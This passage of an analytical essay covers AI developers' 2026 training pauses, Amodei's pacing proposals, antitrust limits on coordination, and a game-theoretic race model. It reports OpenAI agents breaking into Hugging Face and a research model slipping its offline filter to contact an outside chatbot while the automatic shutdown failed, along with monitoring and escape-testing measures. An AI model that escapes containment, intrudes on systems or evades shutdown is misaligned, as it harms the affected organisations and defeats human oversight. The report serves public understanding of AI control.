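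Companies with this much influence might also be able to slow AI if their interests changed. The veto of SB 1047, Colorado's retreat and Bores's defeat suggest that corporate pressure can affect AI law. The companies also pooled their money, which gives some support to Goertzel's premise that corporations can act together.

Almost everything the technology companies achieved was to stop or weaken a law. Blocking a bill takes only one governor in a state, or 41 senators in Congress. A company that wants a federal law to slow AI has to win over both houses and the president, and its rivals can stop it at any one of those points. The technology companies faced the same difficulty when they wanted a new law, and they lost 99 to 1 in the Senate. The rules that make AI hard to regulate would also make it hard for a corporation to suppress.

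They would protect it much less if the frontier developers themselves asked for a limit, because the best-funded opponents of regulation would then join a public that is already worried. In November 2026, Amodei outlined a law to pace AI development, and one of Trump's advisers called it regulatory capture, meaning an industry's use of regulation for its own benefit. The chances of passing such a law depend less on the industries that AI threatens than on whether OpenAI, Google and Meta would support it once it had a real chance.

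| | Companies seeking lighter rules | Anthropic | Industries AI threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Freedom to build and sell AI quickly | Preventing a catastrophe, with rules close to its existing practice | Payment, and protection from competition |
| Means | Lobbying, lawsuits, and at least $54 million on the midterms through Leading the Future | Negotiating amendments and funding Public First | Copyright suits, with some support for SB 1047 |
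| Length of delay | None to AI; they helped delay California's rules by about 15 months (September 2024–January 2026) | None visible | None visible from AI safety laws |
| What ended it | SB 53, for California's rules | No delay to end | No delay to end |

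## AI companies' pauses and calls for a slowdown in 2026

Between August and October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, for about 25 days in all. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also endorsed pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without stopping development. Goertzel had predicted that large corporations would band together to postpone a Singularity, and this is the closest any group of them has come.

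### From a promise to pause to a first pause

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it replaced this with a narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and also saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

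By the summer, Anthropic was asking for limits on all frontier AI developers. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

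On 28 July, employees of the American frontier developers published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 people signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic both promoted it. Amodei signed it, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). The letter was easy to support because it did not call for an actual slowdown.

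OpenAI had admitted a week earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents carried out about 17,600 operations, and the company had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to hack well enough to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules.

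After the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold but continued with smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also extended a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to Liu Xiaojie's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

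OpenAI's competitors did not join its slowdown. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts it with Meta's acceleration. Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training, slows development pace amid safety concerns*.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

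In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, on 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm of agents could cause a catastrophe. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

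Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter asking for one, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. From current models, they can learn both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Amodei thought slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and if developers used that time well.

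The essay proposes three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other developers did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. CzechCrunch describes these limits as checkpoints, where a model that could escape ordinary containment, for example, would need certification before its developer went further. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that one can be verified.

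The other company heads replied quickly, but only Altman made a new commitment. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the right path and linked it to his own plan for an industry-wide standards body.

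Governments were less welcoming. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His response was close to what people at West Point had told Chalmers to expect. The Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. This complaint had some basis, because Amodei wanted to keep American restrictions on exports of advanced chips while asking China to cooperate.

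Both governments later accepted some smaller measures. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged steps similar to embedding evaluators across the industry.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

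### The second pause and the November proposals

OpenAI's next pause followed another escape. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline, through which it contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools.

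OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to escape, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

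On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block dangerous models, even those used only within the company that developed them. To slow recursive self-improvement, the law would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

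The same day, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and try a 14-day waiting period of its own.

### How much time the measures buy

The two OpenAI pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, which together equal 3% to 7% of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. They stopped only some of the work at one company, and OpenAI's researchers could keep analysing results and planning experiments. Google released two versions of Gemini 4 in October, so customers did not have to wait for OpenAI.

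In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of Anthropic's measures and the proposed law. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants a much longer slowdown.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait after each advance | About 2 weeks until AI automates all AI research, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
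| A 60- to 90-day wait after each advance | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

These are middle estimates from wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. In the model, a six-week pause causes a delay of only a few days because the company's other research continues.

A waiting period matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose the first new model takes 120 days and each model halves the time needed for the next. Ten models would then take about 240 days. A 75-day wait after each of the first nine would stretch this to about 915 days if all development stopped during the waits. The real delay would be shorter because people and older models would keep working, but a rule like this could still prevent the fastest kind of intelligence explosion.

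Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects reducing them that far to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause automated AI research now to gain time for an agreement between the two countries, and he thinks even the 60- to 90-day rule would provide far too little time.

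### Why one developer rarely stops alone

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

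A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team scores *1 − e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With *n* teams and capabilities between 0 and *μ*, each team's best choice of safety, given that the others do the same, is

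*μ / (ne)*,

up to the maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

If everyone can see everyone's capability, only the leader's advantage over the second team matters. Call that advantage *Δ* and the leader's safety *s*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s − Δ*, which is also about what it would score on average. If it stays behind, it scores *(1 − e)s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *es* is no greater than *Δ*, so the leader can choose a safety level of

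*Δ / e*,

again up to 1. In other words, a leader can spend its lead on safety.

The table applies these formulas with *μ* equal to 1, so that capability and safety matter about equally.

| Enmity | Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capabilities | Chance if everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |

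The percentages illustrate how adding teams and knowing rivals' progress both raise the danger, though they are not forecasts. Teams take almost no safety precautions when they know they are nearly level, but moderate precautions when they don't know this. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because evaluators who verify that a company is keeping an agreement might also reveal how close the race is. They would minimize this risk by reporting on safety practices but not capabilities.

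A simpler version with two equally capable developers shows why each would want the other to slow down first. A careful developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and a hasty one 80%. If only one is hasty, it wins the race. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning. Each developer values its own safe win at 100, a rival's safe win at 50 and a disaster at 0. The table gives the first developer's average result.

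| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| First developer is careful | 67.5 | 40 |
| First developer is hasty | 80 | 60 |

Each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both were careful. The outcome depends on how much they dislike losing to each other. If each valued the other's safe win at 78 or more, neither would gain by rushing while the other was careful. A value that high seems unlikely, because Altman, Amodei and Musk have spent years competing for staff and money, and Musk has sued Altman.

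Yet OpenAI twice stopped alone. The pauses were short and probably did little to weaken its position, much as a leader in the race model can give up part of its lead. The model also leaves out damage that falls mainly on the company responsible. OpenAI's agents had prompted a Senate investigation, and the company had to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. A developer that cannot contain its own models has a selfish reason to stop until it can, even if its rivals continue. That reason disappears once it fixes the fault, and OpenAI resumed training as soon as it had done so.

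### Agreements between rivals

American antitrust law makes it risky for two developers to agree to be careful, even if both would gain from it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering the companies' reasons. For most others, they apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

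An agreement between AI companies to train fewer models or release them later could look like a limit on output under antitrust law, and good intentions would be a poor defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because cheap engineering might be unsafe. The Court rejected this argument and held that companies may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. People harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

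In an older case, from 1969, the Justice Department accused the four main American car makers and their trade association of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment. According to the complaint, they had agreed not to fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, although they could have done so a year earlier. The car makers fitted the controls to 1966 cars in California after the state approved devices made by outside companies. They settled the case without admitting anything. If the charge was true, it supports Goertzel's premise that corporations can act together against a technology, though this technology raised their costs and the alleged delay was short.

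Some forms of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Rivals can usually share information about security flaws and help write technical standards, provided they don't use the standards to exclude competitors. They may also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case truckers brought against railways for campaigning against them. Amodei and Altman can therefore jointly ask Congress for a 90-day waiting period, but they would take a serious legal risk by privately agreeing to observe one.

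Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. He wants the government to sponsor the talks and grant an exemption from antitrust law, according to CzechCrunch. Altman thinks the companies do not need an exemption. He is probably right about what they have done so far, since OpenAI decided on its own to pause and Anthropic decided on its own to admit evaluators. Those separate decisions do not show that companies could agree to a binding limit on the speed of progress without an exemption. By late September, the public calls for a slowdown had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

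### How close this comes to Goertzel's alliance

Parts of the 2026 proposals resemble what Goertzel described. The leaders of rival corporations foresaw something like an intelligence explosion and wanted to restrain it together. They turned to the state because no company could bind the others. Amodei's speed limit directly targets recursive self-improvement, and regulators and evaluators would do part of the job that Goertzel gave to his AI Nanny.

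The company heads asking for a slowdown still want to build the technology. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and to help create "a world of abundance", which is what Goertzel thought corporations would dread. In their published reasons, none of them mentions the end of money or the fate of shareholders. The delay they want is temporary, and Amodei rejects a full stop.

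Goertzel also expected corporations to resist while the people in them went along with the change. At the frontier developers, much of the pressure to slow down has come from the staff. More than a thousand signed the July letter, several resigned in protest, and OpenAI researchers raised the concerns that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. In 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to resign en masse to bring back their chief executive. If employees at the frontier developers continue to worry about safety, the same threat could slow AI development.

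### Fear, market position or publicity

Critics doubt that safety is the real reason. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Sacks also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Others describe a joint slowdown as a cartel.

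Leading companies would benefit from a slowdown in several ways. If it applied to everyone, developers would have time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", as Amodei puts it. Testing and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same for any developer, so they are a heavier burden on small ones. Restrictions on chip exports would hold back Chinese competitors. A company that is ahead, as Anthropic was in revenue by the second quarter, would prefer the race to slow while it leads.

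The details of the November plan fit this explanation less well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws and injured people to remain free to sue. Companies seeking protection usually ask for the opposite, as technology companies did when they tried to override state AI laws. If the waiting period applied only to models well ahead of existing ones, it would also restrict the leader most, because followers could catch up while the leader waited. Anthropic's rivals endorsed pacing too, including Musk's xAI and OpenAI, which had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue, though they might hope to gain from slowing the leader.

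Publicity alone is a weaker explanation, though the timing makes it plausible. Amodei's first essay appeared six weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, and Alberto mentions the view that it was marketing for the share sale. Warnings about a product's immense power can attract investors. But Amodei's second essay came after Anthropic had raised the money, and it included a delay to the company's own training. Some motive remained after the listing, because insiders still hold shares they may want to sell.

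Liu reports that some people online had a different doubt about OpenAI. They suspected that safety could become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell a cautious pause from a failed run. OpenAI was also under pressure from investors because its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter. However, it published details of its agents' escapes, including its own failed shutdown, and it would be odd to invent such embarrassing details as cover.

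Fear of the technology explains the most, including the staff letter, the resignations and Amodei's willingness to propose limits on his own company. Albergotti, a technology editor with long experience of corporate claims, concluded that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". Fear can also coexist with self-interest, since an Anthropic executive might sincerely want a slowdown and, without cynicism, choose the version that hurts Anthropic least.

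The companies deny that they are acting for profit. Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of hype or regulatory capture, and that it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Altman says that OpenAI cares "very deeply about AI safety". A company could make either statement whether or not it was sincere, so conduct is better evidence of its motives.

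The strongest evidence that a company sincerely wants a slowdown would be conduct that loses it business and is hard to publicize. If a developer withheld a finished model for months while a rival took its customers, neither market position nor publicity would explain the delay well. So far, the known delays have been too short to show this. Lobbying would provide further evidence once Congress considers a bill with binding limits. If a company praised slower development in public but worked against such a bill in private, that would show its public support was insincere.

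Internal documents could help show why the companies paused or called for a slowdown. Historians learned why AT&T shelved its answering machine from memos the company had kept for decades. The antitrust suit and the Senate's investigation of OpenAI might reveal similar records much sooner. Embedded evaluators could also report whether a pause stopped the intended work. Mowshowitz complains, though, that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

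### The four questions for the builders

| | OpenAI's pauses | Anthropic and the calls for pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Containing its own models, and limiting the damage from earlier escapes | Mainly fear of losing control of AI, with some commercial advantage in a joint slowdown |
| Means | Stopping part of its own training and holding back a model | Public appeals, proposed legislation and a delay to Anthropic's own training |
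| Length of delay | About 25 days of some work (two weeks in August, then 20 September–1 October); the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | At least six weeks for one Anthropic model, from 30 November; none yet for the industry |
| What ended it | Repairs to security and monitoring | Anthropic's delay is continuing; Trump and China rejected the wider slowdown |
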